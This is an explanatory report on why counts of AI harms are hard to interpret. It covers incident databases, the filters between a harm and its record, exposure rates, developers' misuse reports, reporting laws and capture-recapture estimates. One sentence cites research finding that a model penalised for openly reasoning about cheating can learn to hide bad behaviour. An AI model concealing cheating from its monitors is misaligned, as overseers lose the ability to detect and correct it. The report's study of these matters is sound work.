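The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that uses software at every step. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The software then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match. This leaves about 10 entries a day, although the same page also gives an average of 30.

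Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, about ten times as many entries as in the AI Incident Database. By mid-September 2026 the OECD website showed more than 17,000 entries. That figure is not a count of harms, because it includes thousands of events that had not harmed anyone.

Duplicates inflate the count further. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a teenager dies in March, the parents sue in June and the company settles in December, the monitor may list three incidents. A scam that one local newspaper covers once will produce one entry at most. Duplicates therefore inflate the count most for harms that stay in the news.

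Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the apparent increase from about tenfold to threefold, and the remaining numbers were too small to show a trend.

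The software can also accept weak evidence. One OECD entry covers a claim that an AI model had replaced most of a software development workforce. The machine-written explanation calls the information "unverified and anonymous" but still classifies the event as an incident because the claim describes actual job losses.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and tried to remove duplicates. They used a language model to compare similar records up to 45 days apart, and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor.

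### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Two cases show how differently these filters can work. The first is a fake video of a president announcing his country's surrender, like the one of Volodymyr Zelensky that Our World in Data lists among notable incidents. The second is the earlier example of a swindler who phones a woman using a clone of her grandson's voice. Suppose she sends the swindler €4,000 for bail.

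Somebody has to be able to notice a harm for it to be detected. Huge numbers of people see the video, and the president can go on television to deny it. The grandmother discovers the fraud only when she next speaks to her grandson about the money, which may be weeks later if the caller made her promise to keep it secret.

At the attribution stage, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. Experts can examine the video frame by frame, but the grandmother has only her memory of a voice on a bad line and may conclude the caller was a good mimic. Attribution is often incomplete even in well-known cases. Atherton told Booth that reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta, which owns both, without identifying the tools the scammers used.

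An incident can be recorded only if evidence of it exists and survives. People keep copies of the video after platforms delete it, but nobody recorded the phone call, so the main evidence is a bank transfer that the grandmother authorised herself.

The evidence must then reach someone who will report it, a step Mengesha and colleagues call disclosure. Journalists will find the video without help, but they will hear about the call only if the grandmother or someone she has told contacts them. Many victims tell no official body. Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the American financial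 regulator, and fewer than 2 per cent appeared in the company's own filings.

An incident enters a database only if a contributor or the database's software finds a report of it. Several contributors will probably submit the video. If a regional Portuguese newspaper prints a paragraph about the grandmother, a contributor has to come across it to submit it. The OECD's software will find it only if Event Registry covers that newspaper and tags the story as being about AI.

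The last filter, scope, is whether the case fits the database's definition of an incident. Both cases probably do, since the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and the OECD includes harm to property. A wider definition would therefore not bring in more calls like this one.

Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate how many cases pass each filter, so the percentages below are invented. Each is the chance that a case passes a filter after passing all the earlier ones. Multiplying them gives the detection probability.

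| Filter | Fake video of a president | Voice-clone call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 80% |
| Attribution | 90% | 25% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 10% |
| Capture | 80% | 30% |
| Scope | 100% | 100% |
| All six | 65% | 0.3% |

Each filter stops at most nine in ten of the calls, but only three in a thousand pass them all and reach the database. The ratio b/p from the earlier formula is 216, so more than 200 calls could replace each fake video without raising the recorded count.

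A campaign that taught every victim to recognise a cloned voice would have the same effect as the hotline in the earlier example. Attribution would rise from 25 to 100 per cent and the number of recorded calls would quadruple, but the database would still miss almost 99 per cent of cloned-voice calls.

### Separating harm from exposure

To read trends from such incomplete data, Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrow monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on American public roads each year.

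They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If an authoritative source has the figure, they use it. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together determine the category.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
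|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |
| Unclassifiable | Data cannot establish one or both trends | |

A shift from broad to precise harm would often be classed as Concentrating. Suppose fraudsters send a million identical emails one year and deceive 100 people, then send 10,000 tailored messages the next year and deceive 200. Exposure falls by 99 per cent, while harm per message rises from one victim per 10,000 messages to one per 50.

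To see this, an analyst must know how many messages the fraudsters sent and how many people they deceived. Suppose instead that the public record contains 30 of the first year's victims and four of the second year's, and that the only exposure figure is the number of internet users, which has hardly changed. Harm per exposure then appears to fall while exposure stays flat, so the same shift looks like Receding.

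### How the chatbot estimate works

The method's main example is the earlier estimate of harmful chatbot conversations in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot in a given week. They combined ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the proportion of its users who live in the United States, and arrived at about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

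OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots, which gave the totals of 4 million conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025. They then inferred from OpenAI's published test results for several of its models that chatbots responded badly in about 60 per cent of such conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. These rates gave the figures of 2.4 million harmful conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025.

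The rate of harm fell from 60 per cent of conversations to about 33 per cent. Because exposure tripled, the case counts as Mitigating even though the number of harmful conversations rose. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimate and 1.5 in the exposure estimate, they gave Mitigating a weight of 59 per cent, Unclassifiable 32 per cent and Escalating 10 per cent.

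One weakness of the estimate is that it assumes competitors' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots that had not improved at all, the overall rate would be about 42 per cent. That is still well below 60 per cent, so the conclusion that conversations became safer would hold. The absolute numbers are less reliable because OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, and chatbots may respond better in ordinary ones.

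Yearly totals also do not show what happened within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. In between, the number grew with the number of users, then dropped when OpenAI introduced safer models. Comparing annual totals therefore shows harm rising, although by the end of 2025 it had returned to roughly its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

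### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026), a management professor who advised the project behind the framework, calls the count of harms the numerator and exposure the denominator. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* argues that missing exposure data is the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

Self-driving cars are his exception, because American regulators collect crash reports and companies publish their cars' mileage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The mileage figures are partly extrapolated, but the fall is large enough that the case received a 91 per cent weight for Mitigating.

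For most other uses of AI, the total number of uses is unknown. Santoro notes that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences. The total is also unknown for face recognition searches, which can lead to wrongful arrests when they return false matches. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs.

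Other cases have several possible denominators. A hospital could divide the number of patients harmed by the number of AI outputs, clinical decisions that used AI, or patient visits during which an AI system was running. Suppose it recorded ten patients harmed, a million outputs, 20,000 decisions and 5,000 visits. The rate would be 0.001% per output, 0.05% per decision or 0.2% per visit. If the software doubled its output by adding background alerts that nobody read, the rate per output would halve, but patients would be no safer.

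An average can also conceal harm to a small group. Santoro wants medical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and the kind of care patients receive. Similarly, a low rate of abuse across all users of a service may hide a high rate among the journalists or teenage girls whom abusers target.

The OECD sometimes measures incidents as a share of all AI news. Its website notes that this share has declined even though incidents seem to receive more attention. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety. Both measures describe what journalists cover. If newspapers print more articles about AI companies' stock prices, the share of AI news devoted to incidents can fall while harm rises.

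Even if police count their searches accurately, the recorded rate of wrongful arrests per search will be too low when some of those arrests never become public. If the chance that a wrongful arrest becomes public halves, the recorded rate will also halve, even if the true rate is unchanged.

### Why deliberate abuse is harder to classify

The framework assumes that biases are stable, which is less plausible for deliberate abuse than for a chatbot's failures. MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, labels about half of them as intentional, so the problem affects much of the record.

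Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful. They compared the number of data breaches at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in the year to October 2024 and the following year. The incident databases contained only a few matches, so the researchers turned to annual reports from Verizon, an American telecommunications company that gathers data from investigators, insurers and law enforcement.

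| Breaches in Verizon's data | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large financial organisations | 117 | 50 |
| Financial organisations of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| All financial organisations | 927 | 1,300 |

Recorded breaches at large firms more than halved (first row), but Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects random variation and changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Firm size was unknown for about 70 per cent of the sector's breaches, so the figures could not show whether breaches at large firms rose or fell. The data also seemed to leave out most failed attacks. Breaches made up 87 per cent of recorded incidents at large firms in the first year and 96 per cent in the second, probably because firms dealt with unsuccessful attacks internally.

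Exposure was even harder to estimate. It is the number of attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed, and no combination of sources gave a usable figure. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate only the number of firms of this size, at 1,500 to 2,500. They judged that attacks per firm had probably increased but could not say by how much, so they labeled the case Unclassifiable.

No source separated attacks that used AI from those that did not, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that attackers used AI in practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector. The assumption may be reasonable for 2025, but they acknowledge that there was little concrete evidence of such use until early 2024. Treating both years alike hides any growth in attackers' use of AI.

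Deepfake investment scams, which use fake video, images or voices, were also Unclassifiable. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI published no such count for earlier years. The best available measure of exposure was the number of American adults who use the internet, roughly 249 million. That number has barely changed since 2023, so complaints per user follow almost the same trend as total complaints.

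Mengesha and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity experts or government authorities may have the missing information. Until someone provides it, the label "Unclassifiable" is more useful than a guess because it marks which data are missing.

### Gaps in the record of harm to children

The choice of database can greatly change how much harm a researcher finds. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Some of this difference may come from related entries that the OECD's software failed to merge.

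Sexualised depictions of children were the most often recorded type of harm, with 316 cases, followed by sexual exploitation with 131 and addiction or compulsive use with 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects which harms become public, not how common they are. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot may do serious damage without producing an event that a journalist could report.

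AI incident databases include a case from Almendralejo, Spain, in which students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The abuse became visible because the images spread through messaging groups. If a student had made one image and kept it on his phone, neither the girl nor a reporter would have known about it.

Jiao and colleagues point out that every account reached them through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child. They used mostly English sources and did not record the countries involved. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out unreported incidents and overrepresent cases about large companies from English-speaking countries. Neither study estimates how many cases are missing.

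### What the databases can do without complete counts

The organisations that run the databases acknowledge most of these limits. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* tells readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", meaning those well known enough for the popular or research press to cover. The OECD says its entries probably represent only a subset of incidents worldwide and calls them a useful starting point.

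The main defence of incident databases is that a record can help prevent a harm without measuring how common it is. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he founded the AI Incident Database after seeing companies repeat one another's mistakes. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators study each crash to prevent the next one. A detailed account of how one chatbot failed a suicidal teenager can help engineers improve another chatbot, even if nobody knows how many similar failures occurred.

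Early warning also needs only a few cases. The first confirmed voice-clone scam shows that such scams are possible, whether ten have happened or 10,000. The warning may still come late if the first hundred victims tell nobody. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of the time between each recorded incident and its first published report.

The entries can also be used to study how different parts of society respond when AI causes harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) did this in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysing 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports. Relying on news is less of a problem here, because public reactions are part of what they were studying. They also note that the database had invited developers and the organisations using AI to add their own accounts, but very few had.

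Mengesha and colleagues use the databases to set a lower bound on harm, since there must be at least as many cases as the genuine ones on record. Duplicates, near misses and unproven allegations make this bound less certain, but they argue that so much harm goes unreported that the bound usually holds. Government officials told them that even a minimum figure would help with risk assessments. For some harms, however, the minimum is too low to be informative, as when there are twelve database entries and an estimated 4 million harmful conversations.

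Some of the confusion about the totals comes from the databases' own descriptions. McGregor emphasises learning from failures, but in the same article calls the AI Incident Database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". A reader who takes that literally could reasonably treat a rise in entries as a rise in harm.

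## What AI developers and mandatory reports reveal about misuse

AI developers can discover misuse through the abuser's own requests, which pass through their servers, whereas news coverage usually starts with a victim or a witness. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company's investigators then looked for the campaign online and found videos with fewer than ten views and posts with almost no replies, so a journalist would have had little reason to notice it.

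### What developers can see

Developers can see which account sent a request, what it asked for and how the model replied, and they can connect requests from different days. A request to translate a friendly message into Syrian Arabic reveals little by itself. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, connects such requests to an attempt to recruit informers with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator, possibly a contractor for Chinese state security, had also used Claude to pick out people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang.

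Such a case can enter a developer's records without passing the six filters between a harm and a news-based database. Outsiders rarely see those records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning, which could help explain why an incident happened. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and share them with investigators on request.

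Developers know much less about what happens outside their services. OpenAI banned a scam network, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write daily reports giving each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI concluded that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. However, it could not verify the scammers' figures, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their supervisors. The victims' banks could see the payments but not the conversations that led to them.

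### What the published figures count

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, one of the larger published samples. It included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the total number of bans was higher. Verizon's 2026 breach report used a similar sample of 793 "threat actors" who had broken Anthropic's rules up to February 2026. The first figure is a count of accounts and the second is a count of actors, who may have several accounts each, so the difference of 39 does not represent a month's growth.

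The median actor in Verizon's sample sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to the trade publication TechTarget. These results describe the people Anthropic caught, who may have been less careful than those it missed.

Most other reports consist of case studies. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to weapons development. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so the number of cases in each category does not show which kind of misuse is most common.

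The number of cases also depends on how a company chooses to publish, and a plot of OpenAI's counts from 2026 would mostly show its publication schedule. Its February report described seven operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covered two groups of accounts. The company then published reports on single operations, including *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) in July and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. In October it reported on two more influence campaigns, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

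The number of accounts also has little to do with the number of people harmed. The first three operations below come from Anthropic's September report. The fourth, an attempt to copy the technology behind ChatGPT, comes from The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

| Operation | Accounts | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Phone surveillance platform in Mali | 1 | About 25 million SIM cards |
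| Iranian domestic surveillance units | 16 | 6,388 people profiled in a year, by one unit's own count |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | Audience unknown |
| Copying of OpenAI's model | More than 15,000 | The company itself |

A single campaign like the last one can make up so much of a yearly total that it hides changes in other kinds of misuse. If OpenAI had banned 15,000 accounts for copying its model and 1,000 for fraud, doubling the number of fraud accounts would raise the total by only 6 per cent.

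Both companies also rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads. The Bangladeshi operation, which mass-produced invented news stories, was in Category Three. Anthropic put an operation it linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, in Category Two. The operators had used Claude to impersonate a real activist in private conversations with his contacts, and had compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The ratings may be right about spread, but they are a poor guide to harm when an operation targets a few chosen people.

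Adding the companies' figures together would count some abusers twice. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI warned it about an abuser who kept returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that abusers increasingly used several models. The same victims also recur across reports. Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, is a target in OpenAI's February and June reports and in Anthropic's September report, but none of the three shows how often he was harassed in total.

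### Why the counts are hard to read as trends

Better detection can raise the number of bans even while misuse falls, as with the hotline in the earlier example, and companies keep improving their detection. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated the software that flags its highest-risk users and began looking for warning signs that the study had revealed. Its September report also includes six cases of conventional weapons development, a category Anthropic says it has identified since its previous report in November 2025, though people may have used Claude for weapons before then.

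AI developers find some cases of misuse with outside help. OpenAI began investigating the scam operation in its July report after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. If companies share more leads, they will find more cases even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

The counts also mix harm that occurred with harm that was prevented. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's own research, activity on its Gemini models, and the work of its security business Mandiant, which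 helps organisations after a break-in, so one report can include both averted and completed attacks.

Anthropic's cases vary just as much, though each counts as a disrupted operation. Anthropic banned a surveillance vendor's account while the product was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages against real people. By contrast, hackers it linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had already stolen more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

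Companies could make their figures more useful by separating misuse they stopped early from misuse they found afterwards. Even then, a refusal would not always mean the harm was prevented. In the Takaichi case, the campaign went ahead after the model refused.

### When abusers move to unmonitored models

A ban has even less effect once an abuser no longer needs the developer's service. The one account in Mali belonged to a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service. The consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it. The case counts as one disruption, but Anthropic will have no record if an officer uses the platform to investigate a journalist next year.

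OpenAI found something similar in China. The user who asked about Takaichi described a network of hundreds of staff who also used Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. But the move to local models is incomplete. OpenAI's June report describes other Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres. OpenAI said it could not determine why they had chosen an American model.

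Abusers can also use a monitored service through someone else's account. According to Anthropic, the hackers linked to ShinyHunters stole AI keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer may see such requests, but they appear to come from the key's owner, so it cannot assume that each account used for abuse represents one abuser.

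Verizon's finding that attackers mostly use AI for common techniques suggests that a cheap local model may be good enough for many attackers. But developers cannot tell from their records how many attackers have left monitored services and how many used private models from the start. Developers' counts of misuse should fall if attackers leave, but could stay level while total misuse grows if attackers use private models from the start.

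Suppose 1,000 abusers use a monitored service and 100 use private models. A year later, 500 use the service and 900 use private models, so the total has risen from 1,100 to 1,400. If the company detects 30 per cent of abusers on its service in both years, bans fall from 300 to 150. If it doubles its detection rate to 60 per cent, bans stay at 300. An unchanged number of bans could therefore hide both a large improvement in detection and a large rise in abuse elsewhere.

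Models' own behaviour offers a limited parallel. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others (2025), which found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about how to cheat on a task can lead it to hide bad behaviour.

### What companies must report by law

Legal duties to report could produce more consistent records than voluntary reports, since companies could not choose which cases to disclose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which serves a different aim from recording harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

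| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents of the same kinds | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
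| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Reports confidential; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems for hiring and policing. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" began in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The Act presumes systemic risk when training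 took more than 10^25 calculations.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The RAISE Act applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

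These reports may not give even officials a usable record. Mengesha and colleagues note that European companies will send their reports to different authorities, depending on the type of system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine them.

In June 2026 members of the US House of Representatives introduced a broader bill, H.R. 9333. McGregor writes that it would define terms from vulnerabilities and accidents to misuse and catastrophes, and prepare for federal reporting. It would start with voluntary measures, and he expects a difficult political fight over thresholds. His account mentions no reporting deadline or duty to publish. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

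### Would anyone have to report spyware on one journalist's phone?

Suppose a security service uses a general-purpose chatbot to help write spyware, installs the spyware on the phone of one journalist in Italy, and reads her messages. The chatbot's developer later finds the service's requests in its logs.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems probably would not apply, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally classed as one. The rules for the most capable models might apply, since spying on a journalist can breach European laws that protect fundamental rights. But the developer would have to know that someone had installed the spyware, and decide whether its model had contributed enough to count as an indirect cause. The developer's logs might show only the code.

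The developer would not have to report the case in California or New York, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one hacked phone is not a catastrophe. Even if the spyware helped somebody find and kill the journalist, one death would be below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under H.R. 9333, the case might qualify as misuse, but reporting would initially be voluntary.

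The public would be more likely to learn of such a case from a company's voluntary report. In its September report, Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to develop software for recording what people typed in the messaging app Telegram, and a Chinese police academy student who used Claude to identify ten private citizens for the authorities to control. At present, therefore, voluntary reports reveal precise harms better than mandatory ones do, even though companies choose what to include.

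### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

McGregor attributes much of the silence to the risk of lawsuits. A person who sues over a faulty product must show that it caused harm. An honest internal account of an incident may supply that evidence, and courts can order a company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Lawyers who watched that case may advise an AI company to write down as little as possible.

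Companies collect related information under other names, such as bug reports and user complaints. McGregor suggests that their lawyers turn lessons from incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would not help outsiders learn how often people are harmed.

His explanation also fits what companies do publish. In a misuse report, the main wrongdoer is a fraudster or a foreign government, and the company appears as the one that stopped them. A report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself could become evidence against the company. Besides fear of liability, the difference probably reflects companies' need to protect their customers' privacy and their own reputations.

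McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents. Officials and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and both sides benefit. Collecting evidence of harmful products is more contentious because it can increase the liability of powerful companies. A government with a working system for security incidents could then extend it to other harms.

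How much this would help depends on what counts as a security incident. Wei and Heim use the term for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as a break-in at a developer. A government using that definition would not record the spyware case, because the chatbot worked as usual. McGregor also mentions the growing sophistication of AI-enabled attacks, which suggests a wider definition that could include spyware. Neither definition would clearly cover a fake nude of a classmate or a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

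Wei and Heim point out that a reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but rarely does both well, because companies will not volunteer information that could lead to a fine. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. NASA can guarantee anonymity, and people who report receive some protection from penalties.

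*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that sets technical standards, combined with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. It also urges insurers to pool data from their customers. Insurers may learn of losses that never reach the news, but only from customers whose policies cover those losses.

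### The case for high thresholds

A government office could quickly become useless if it received a report of every harmful event. By the earlier estimate, chatbots responded badly in about 4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025, or 11,000 a day. No small team could investigate them all, and a warning about a stolen model might sit unread among the reports. Companies that feared fines might also report trivial cases.

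High thresholds also suit laws such as SB 53, which focus on catastrophes. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, officials need to know within hours or days, and they need technical details that would be dangerous to publish. They do not need that speed or detail for every attempted fraud.

A threshold for single incidents excludes precise harm, however common it becomes. Suppose scammers using cloned voices steal $4,000 from each of 300,000 people. The total loss is $1.2 billion, but each theft is a separate incident, so none comes near California's threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include each theft would produce 300,000 reports.

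Regulators could instead keep high thresholds for urgent reports and require large developers to submit regular totals for smaller harms. A quarterly report might give the number of fraud cases a company confirmed, how many it found before anyone lost money, and whether it had changed its detection methods. This would involve far less paperwork than reporting each case individually. The totals would still miss abuse on private models. Companies would also need a common definition of a case, since one might count 300,000 thefts where another would count the same activity as a single operation.

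## Estimating unrecorded cases from overlapping lists

Nobody can count unrecorded cases directly, but two incomplete lists of the same harm give a clue to their number. If most of the cases on one list also appear on the other, the lists probably cover most of what happened. The smaller the overlap, the more cases are probably missing from both. *Multiple systems estimation* uses the overlap to estimate how many. It is also called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some fish, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Ball used this method to estimate unrecorded killings in Hama, and Gohdes used it to find that internet outages in Syria did not hide killings.

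### The two-list estimate

If two lists contain n1 and n2 cases and have m cases in common, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one organisation lists 300 AI scams, another lists 400, and 200 appear on both lists. The second list includes 200 of the 300 scams on the first, or two thirds. If it also includes two thirds of all scams, its 400 entries are two thirds of an estimated total of 600 (300 × 400 / 200). Together, the lists contain 500 different scams, so about 100 are missing from both.

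The formula depends on four assumptions. The first is a closed population, meaning that both lists cover the same set of events. If one list ran from January to June and the other from July to December, they would share no events even if both were complete. Killings suit the method because a person can die only once, whereas a fraudster can cheat the same person repeatedly.

The second assumption is that the researchers match records correctly. If they fail to recognise 50 of the 200 shared scams, perhaps because a name is misspelt, the estimate rises from 600 to 800. If they wrongly match 50 extra pairs, the estimate drops to 480.

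The lists must also be independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely than any other case to be on the second. If there were 1,000 scams, independent lists of 300 and 400 would share about 120. But if the first organisation passes some of its cases to the second, the lists might share 200, and the estimate would be 600 instead of 1,000. The estimate would be too high if victims who have reported to one organisation see no reason to contact the other.

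Finally, on at least one of the two lists, every case must have the same chance of appearing. Suppose that half of 1,000 cases happen in cities and half in villages, and that each list includes 80 per cent of the city cases and 20 per cent of the village cases. Each list then has 500 cases and they share 340, which gives an estimate of about 735. If the second list's percentages were reversed, the lists would share only 160 cases, and the estimate would be about 1,560. Researchers can correct both errors by estimating city and village cases separately, a technique called stratification, which gives the correct figure of 500 for each group.

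### What a third list adds

With a third list, researchers can measure some of the dependence between the first two. In this invented example, list A again has 300 cases and list B has 400, with 200 cases on both, and list C has 200 cases.

| | On A and B | On A only | On B only | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list C | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not on list C | 120 | 80 | 160 | Unknown |

The top row is complete, so it shows how A and B are related among the cases on C. The usual measure is the odds ratio, (80 × 60) / (20 × 40), which is 6. Independent lists would have an odds ratio of about 1, so A and B tend to include the same cases. If the odds ratio is also 6 in the bottom row, the unknown number is 6 × 80 × 160 / 120, or 640. Adding the 560 known cases gives 1,200, twice the two-list estimate.

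But the odds ratio in the bottom row might be different. If it is 3, the total is 880, and if it is 12, the total is 1,840. All three answers fit the seven known counts perfectly because they differ only in the number of unrecorded cases, so no test on the recorded cases can distinguish between them.

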